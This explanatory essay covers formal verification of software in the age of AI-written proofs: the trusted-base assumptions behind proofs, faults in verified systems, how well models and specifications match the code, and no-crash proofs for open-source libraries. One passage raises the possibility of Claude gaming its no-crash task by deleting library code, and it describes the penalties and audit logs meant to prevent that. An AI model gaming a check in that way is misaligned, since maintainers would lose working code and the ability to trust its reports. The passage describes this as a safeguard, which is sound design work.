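Proved code usually calls code that nobody has proved, so the proof has to assume something about what that code does. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example of how this goes wrong. A programmer declares in Rocq that an outside function always returns at least 3, then connects the name to OCaml code that returns 0. Rocq can now prove that a check on the result always succeeds, yet the check fails when the program runs. Rocq also assumes that a function always gives the same answer for the same input. If the outside function is a counter that returns 1 and then 2, Rocq can prove the two results equal.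 For this reason, CompCert's developers avoided declaring how outside functions behave.

The largest study of such mistakes predates AI-generated code. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that people had written and proved correct. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent even when messages arrive late or a computer crashes.

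The researchers found 16 faults, none of them in the proved protocols. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The other 11 involved the shim layer, the thin layer of mostly unproved code that connects the protocol to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine. Most of them came from a wrong assumption about one of these:

| What the developers assumed | What can happen | Result |
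|---|---|---|
| One read from the network returns a whole request | It returns part of the request | Verdi's server crashes |
| Each message arrives exactly once | The network delivers an old message twice | Chapar replaces new data with old |
| A crash will not interrupt an update to the saved data | The server crashes after erasing the old copy and before saving the new one | Verdi loses data |
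| The program has enough stack memory | A server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | Verdi's server crashes |

The stack fault is the most awkward for advocates of proof, because the function that crashed was generated from proved Rocq code. It called itself once for each missing request, which is harmless in a logic with unlimited memory but can overflow a real stack. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved parts, had no faults in its shim layer. This hints that leaving fewer parts unproved reduces such faults, but the comparison covers only three systems.

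One of the tool faults was in IronFleet's build program, which read Dafny's output only as far as the line that gave the number of errors. If the solver crashed, Dafny reported this on a later line, so the build program reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues also sorted 555 faults that users had reported over a year in four widely used, unproved systems. Only 12 were in the protocols, while 230 were in data storage and 160 in management tools. Proofs of the protocols alone would have prevented about 2% of the reported faults, though these may include some of the hardest to find by testing. In an older study of compilers, which the lean-zip blog post mentions, random testing similarly found faults in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation passes.

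### A proof about a model of the code

In lean-zip, the definitions in the theorem are the ones that Lean compiles and runs. Many other projects prove properties of a separate model of the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case from Anthropic in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs.

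Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they argue that this method cannot establish that the code is correct. The SDK's code is in TypeScript, and the Lean version is Claude's interpretation of it. If Claude leaves out a path that handles errors, the proofs will succeed without it. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and has a commercial interest in persuading readers that a few prompts are not enough. The logical point stands regardless. Write B(P) for everything the program can do, B(M) for everything the model can do, and S for the behaviour that the specification allows. The proof establishes the first of these statements, and the conclusion also needs the second:

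$$B(M) \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad B(P) \subseteq B(M) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B(P) \subseteq S$$

Language models often write specifications that don't match the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark that asks language models to describe real systems in TLA+. When asked to model how the database etcd implements the Raft protocol, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In a specification of another system, ZooKeeper, the servers stored the votes they received in a set, whereas the real code uses a map in which a server's new vote replaces its old one. If a server switches its vote from A to B, the set still contains the vote for A. Frontier models' specifications scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

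Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator, such as those that turn Rust into Lean. Fixing a wrong rule in the translator corrects the translation of every program that uses the rule, whereas fixing one of Claude's translations corrects only that translation. Where no translator exists, they suggest differential fuzzing, which runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Fuzzing requires a model that can run, and it can miss differences on inputs it never tries. For lean-zip, it would mean giving the same files to lean-zip and the C library. Without some such link between the two, lean-zip's theorems are not evidence about the C library.

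### Speed, memory and timing

Like the contract for `Fast_Power`, lean-zip's theorem doesn't cover speed, so the developers measured it separately. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly changed the code and had to restore the proof whenever a change broke it. In one benchmark on 212 MB of files, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds and a compressor written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. However, lean-zip used more memory, and some other libraries were faster.

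Timing can also reveal secrets. Suppose a function compares a guess with a secret password of eight lowercase letters, and its postcondition requires it to return true exactly when the two are equal. The obvious code compares one letter at a time and stops at the first difference, so a guess whose first letter is right takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this difference can find each letter in turn, with at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, about 209 billion. A version that always compares all eight letters meets the same contract without this leak.

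De Moura gives the example of an AI rewriting a library for encrypted connections and adding a branch that depends on the secret key. The rewritten library could still pass every test. A proof can rule out such a branch, but only if its model of the program includes timing. A compiler may also add a branch that the source did not have, so the proof is most reliable when it covers the machine code.

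### Testing the assumptions

A team can start by writing the trusted base down, with a way to check each part. For lean-zip, the list might begin like this:

| The proof assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs | Check them again with an updated kernel and an independent one |
| Compiled functions match their definitions | Compare the two on ordinary and extreme inputs |
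| The runtime handles memory correctly | Fuzz it with tools that detect memory errors |
| The data is smaller than the theorem's limit | Test the size before each call from unproved code |
| The machine has enough memory | Run large inputs under a fixed memory limit |

The list should also name the modules that have no theorems, such as lean-zip's archive reader. An agent can help draft the list, but someone should compare the draft with the theorems, because it is easy to assume that every module in a verified project has been verified.

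Fuzzing is most useful at the boundary between proved and unproved code. In Fonseca and colleagues' study, the faulty parts typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The researchers built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and makes the operating system report errors. Together with tests of the specifications and verification tools, it detected 13 of the 16 faults, though the researchers had designed the toolkit after finding those faults. The lean-zip exercise suggests that an agent can now set up much of this work in a night.

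Besides the precondition checks where unproved code calls proved code, a program needs run-time checks where data from outside reaches the runtime. In lean-zip's archive reader, one comparison would have been enough:

```
if declared_size > bytes_left_in_file
  report "invalid archive"
else
  read declared_size bytes
```

This check would have stopped the 156-byte files from triggering either fault through lean-zip. The runtime overflow would have remained for other Lean programs.

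The verification tools need testing too. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving them programs that should fail verification. A build can include a small function with the postcondition `false` and a body that only returns, and halt if the verifier accepts it. To catch faults like the one in IronFleet's build program, the team should also stop the solver partway through a run and confirm that the build reports a failure.

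## Deciding how much to prove, and what it costs

A team can choose a different level of assurance for each part of a program. For a library that compresses and decompresses files, the levels might be:

| Level | What the team gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time checks only | After compressing a file, the program decompresses it and reports any difference from the original | Slower runs, and users meet the failures |
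| Proof that the program cannot crash | No file, however damaged, makes the library crash or misuse memory | Computing, and a description of the machine |
| Proof of selected properties | Decompressing a compressed file always returns the original | People must choose and review each property |
| Proof of full behaviour | For every input, the output is exactly what the published format requires | People must write and maintain a complete specification |

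Write f(x) for the library's output on input x, Q for a postcondition that may be incomplete, and s(x) for the output that a complete specification requires. The three kinds of proof then establish:

$$\forall x\; \text{run}(x) \neq \text{crash} \qquad\quad \forall x\; Q(x, f(x)) \qquad\quad \forall x\; f(x) = s(x)$$

A decompressor that always returned an empty file would never crash. If the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, decompression would always restore the original. Only the proof of full behaviour rules out both faults.

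### What proof cost before AI

The usual benchmark for how much work verification takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Experts proved that its C code matches its specification. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, estimate that the kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The news summary *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. A person-year of verification therefore covered about 435 lines of code. Because it took so much work, hardly anyone outside research, aviation and cryptography considered verification.

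Proving one property of a design took less work. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the blockchain developer category.xyz describes a proof that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. The property is not obvious, because under certain conditions an account may spend money it normally has to hold in reserve. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now expects agents could do more than 95% of it. Because the proof was about a model of the system, it did not rule out crashes in the running code.

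AI has not made proofs shorter:

| Project | What the proof establishes | Size of the code | Size of the proof | Lines of proof per line or instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, by hand | Compiled code behaves like its source | | | 8 |
| seL4, by hand | The kernel matches its specification | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 |
| SymCrypt code, with agents | Full behaviour | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines | 14 |
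| A typical library test, by Claude | No crash | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 |

The CompCert ratio is from Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). One line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, so the proof in the bottom row is even longer, relative to its source code, than it appears in the table, and it establishes much less than the others. Models can now write proofs that experts used to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this would change the economics of verification, because a proof checker can reject a model's bad proofs without anyone reading them. A longer proof then takes more computing time instead of more expert time.

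### No-crash theorems for 123 libraries

The largest test of this idea so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), published with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Developers had written this code long before the project and fuzzed it for years, so the faults the project exposed were presumably mostly human ones.

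Existing code is hard to prove correct mainly because it rarely has a specification. Anthropic and Theorem used fuzz tests instead. All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had at least one harness, a small program that passes random bytes to the library. The pipeline turns a harness into a theorem, as Lim and colleagues describe.

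It first compiles the harness and library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into visible crashes. The pipeline then combines the program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates a statement of this form:

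$$\forall x,\; |x| < 64\text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \forall e \in E:\; \text{run}(x, e) \text{ ends normally}$$

E is the set of responses and memory layouts that the description of Linux allows. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

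The theorem requires the program to end normally, so it also rules out infinite loops, a fault that Shafique and colleagues found more often in AI rewrites than in the originals. With some harnesses, the proof covers more. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and stops with an error if the output differs from the input, proving that it never fails also proves that decompression restores the input.

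When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead. An obvious way for Claude to cheat would be to remove code until the library does nothing and so cannot crash. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit.

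The pipeline produced proofs for 239 harnesses and exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, lists logic errors and a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat among them.

The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude could not prove some programs, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for those.

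Lim and colleagues say the token cost of writing proofs is one of the things that must fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. If a line of Rocq takes about ten tokens, a typical proof of 600,000 lines takes six million, and all 239 proofs take about 1.8 billion. Failed attempts would add to that, while scripts that generate repetitive steps would reduce it. This is affordable for a library that millions of devices use, but harder to justify for an internal tool with twenty users.

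### What a fuzz test leaves out

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzzing harness is a poor specification. It is meant to feed random bytes to a library quickly, so it usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, but other programs may call the library differently.

They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. `h.cap` is the total length of the data and `h.pos` is the current position. In simplified form, its reading function is:

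```
read (h, buffer, len)
  if h.pos >= h.cap then return 0      -- nothing left to read
  if len > h.cap then len := h.cap     -- should be h.cap - h.pos
  copy len bytes from position h.pos into buffer
  h.pos := h.pos + len
  return len
```

The copy is safe only if pos + len ≤ cap, but the function guarantees only len ≤ cap. The two conditions are the same when pos is 0. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so pos is always 0 when it reads, and the no-crash theorem is true. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data reads 16 bytes past the end.

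Making random calls instead would not work, because some of them would read before opening the data or after closing it, and the resulting crashes would be the caller's fault under Meyer's division of responsibility. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can turn their input into every sequence of calls the library's contract permits, and no others. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for proving agents. The proofs will be harder because they have to cover sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

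Reusing fuzz tests avoided the work of writing a contract that states who may call what, in which order and with which arguments, but a proof that covers the whole library needs one.

The theorems also depend on a simplified machine. They cover single-threaded programs with a 64 MB memory limit and all their libraries built in. The team could raise the memory limit by generating the statements again and repeating the proofs. The choice of machine is harder to change, because most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, separately.

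Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much more complicated x86 code can be than RISC-V code. One glibc function for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor his team used, while the equivalent function in the RISC-V work has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. After about six weeks, the team had a proof covering complete runs of a small x86 program with glibc built in. The proof assumes one particular processor and does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up.

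### Why these proofs are kept apart from the source

Most proofs described so far concern source code, and there are good reasons to keep them beside it. The no-crash proofs, however, concern the compiled program, so they have no natural place in the source files. A 600,000-line proof would also make the code in most libraries hard to find.

Because the proof is separate from the code, maintainers don't have to annotate or rewrite anything, which matters for volunteers with no interest in proof. One description of the processor works for programs written in C, C++, Rust or hand-written machine code, whereas source-level tools need a separate description of each language. There is also no need to trust the compiler for the exact program that Claude proved. Anyone with the program, the statement and the proof can check the result without trusting whoever produced it, as in Necula's proof-carrying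 code.

Claude's proof covers a test build for RISC-V with extra memory checks, but the released library that people run is normally built for another processor without those checks. Applying the proof to the released version means trusting the compiler again. The source also contains no contract to guide an agent that is adding a feature.

Changes also take more work. A programmer can rewrite the body of the Dafny method `Largest` without disturbing its callers' proofs, as long as its contract stays the same. But a no-crash theorem concerns one exact sequence of machine instructions, so changing a line of the source or updating the compiler can produce a different sequence, which needs its own theorem. Much of the old proof may still work, but somebody has to repeat the process. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs for code that several libraries share as future work.

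### A Python interpreter that Claude wrote

The part of Anthropic's study most relevant to generated code is a Python interpreter that Claude wrote in Rust. It supports a subset of Python, and Verus checked a proof that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter. The proof covers the interpreter's full behaviour at source level, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

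Proving an interpreter correct requires a definition of the language to check it against, and Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that the reference manual covers normal use but gives little detail on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it. In practice, CPython's behaviour defines the language, so any proof about an interpreter relies on a formal definition that someone has derived from that behaviour, and that definition can be wrong.

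Anthropic tested the match by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. That leaves about 850 disagreements. If the proof is valid and its trusted base is sound, these must come from the definition and not from a mistake in Claude's Rust code, which leaves much less to search.

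This is a sensible division of work. The proof covers the relation between the code and the definition for every program in the subset, while random testing covers the relation between the definition and CPython, where no proof is possible. But testing remains the weaker half. Suppose the definition is wrong in a way that affects one random program in ten million. The chance that all 1.7 million tests miss it is

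$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}700{,}000} \approx 84\%$$

The agreement rate also does not show how many mistakes the proof caught while Claude was writing the interpreter, or whether ordinary tests would have caught them too. It is stronger evidence of a model's ability to write and prove a substantial program than of how much safer the proof made that program.

Andrews and Zhang are approaching the definition from the other direction, by having Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's own functions into Lean, line by line. The agent tests each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent reviews the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, which took 613,318 lines of Lean. The work led to 418 bug reports about CPython, including about 55 for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt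 its memory. Writing a definition can therefore be worthwhile even if the team never finishes the proof.

### Selected security properties in Signal

Proving that a messaging app never crashes is not enough, because it could still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used its system AlphaProof Code to prove security properties of the Signal protocol's code, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the result as covering Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

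Cryptographers had long studied the protocol's design, but a coding error can make a sound design insecure. Verifying the compiled program also checks for such errors. As in the work on fuzz tests, the proof was about a harness. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the harness covered sessions and messages between two people, not all of Signal's library.

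Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary gives the proof's length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million for the study, though the two may count different parts. Either figure is far more than anyone could read, so the result depends on the much smaller part that people reviewed. Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article written with AI assistance, puts the reviewed part at about 1% of the code base. Human experts decided what to prove, agents wrote the proofs, and the process took four weeks.

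Schock also describes a test in which the researchers put two previously repaired bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed attempt to prove security, which might mean only that the agent had run out of ideas. It also suggests that the security properties ruled something out, since otherwise the altered code could not have violated them. Two bugs are a very small sample, though, and a model probably didn't write them, since they came from the library's history. The researchers also knew about both bugs in advance, whereas the properties most likely to matter in future are ones nobody thought to state.

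### Full behaviour where a standard exists

Proving full behaviour is most practical when a specification already exists, as it does for cryptographic algorithms, whose published standards seldom change. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used Aeneas, which translates Rust to Lean, to verify code for SymCrypt, a Microsoft cryptography library. Agents wrote the proofs that the code is memory-safe, never stops with an error and returns the right results. Agents also helped translate the standards into Lean, but experts still had to design and review those translations.

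File formats are another good case. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the format's published description. That proof establishes more than lean-zip's main theorem does.

Even with agents, such work can be slow. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) proved 22 theorems about parts of a widely used C library for decompressing files. The theorems establish that the code is memory-safe and that its results are correct if it finishes. Work on the function `lzma_decode` took 1,595 agent sessions. The proofs also exposed undefined behaviour when one of the decoders receives no input. People controlled the specifications throughout, and agents updated the proofs to match approved changes.

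### Upkeep, and software without a stable specification

The first proof is only part of the cost. Suppose it costs C. The code then changes n times, and each repair of the proof costs U. The requirements change m times, and each time people spend R on revising and approving the specification. The total is

$$C + nU + mR$$

AI has reduced C and U sharply. When an agent repaired Ochem's seven-year-old SPARK proof, U fell from several days to an hour. A library with monthly releases would still need its proofs checked, and probably repaired, for each release, but agents can do most of that. R is human attention, and no study has shown it falling nearly as fast. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs take less effort, specification and modelling become the bottleneck.

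The strongest objection to proving everyday programs is that software whose requirements change every week has a large m. Keles (2026) goes further in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, comparing a database to a car's engine, which has a simple, well-defined job, and a user interface to its seat, whose quality no formula defines. He accepts that one can prove some properties of such software, but he thinks it has no uniform notion of correctness. He therefore wants people to state which properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

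Keles's advice on wording is right whether or not one accepts the rest of his argument. "Claude verified 123 libraries" and "Claude proved that 239 test programs cannot crash on inputs under 64 MB" describe the same work, but a user can learn what to expect only from the second. His broader argument applies better to whole products than to their parts. For example, a shop's pages may have no definition of correct, but the requirement that "no customer can see another customer's address" is precise and unlikely to change.

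Sometimes nobody can write down everything a system must do to be correct. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes moving the service through which customers reach Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the main part in about a week, but customers rely on quirks that the tests did not cover, and a complete specification would have been very hard to write. The engineers used the old service as the reference, and teams of agents found and fixed differences between the two. This method gives no guarantee for requests that nobody has sent, and it preserves the old service's mistakes. But it requires no specification, so R is close to zero.

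### Matching the level to the code

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers two ways to invest in verification. The one it describes as lower-risk, though still resource-intensive, is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for people to adopt the verified code. Small programs take less work to prove, wide use lets more people benefit from that work, and the adoption plans matter because verified code protects only the people who install it. For larger systems, the article recommends also looking for measures that work sooner and at greater scale.

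Within one product, the right level depends on who supplies the input, how much harm a fault could do and how often the requirements change. An online shop might divide its code like this:

| Part of the shop | Suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading uploaded images | No crash | Strangers supply the files, and the library probably has a fuzz test already |
| Login and access to accounts | Selected properties | The rules are short, change rarely and matter a great deal |
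| Encryption | Full behaviour | A published standard exists, and the shop can use a library that someone else has proved |
| Discounts and promotions | Run-time checks | The rules change too often for proofs to keep up |
| Page layout | Tests and people's judgement | Nobody can state what correct means |

For the discount code, the team can require that no discount makes a price negative and that the total equals the sum of the discounted prices, even if it doesn't yet know next month's promotions. These checks take only a few additions per order, and if one fails, the shop can stop the order before charging the customer.
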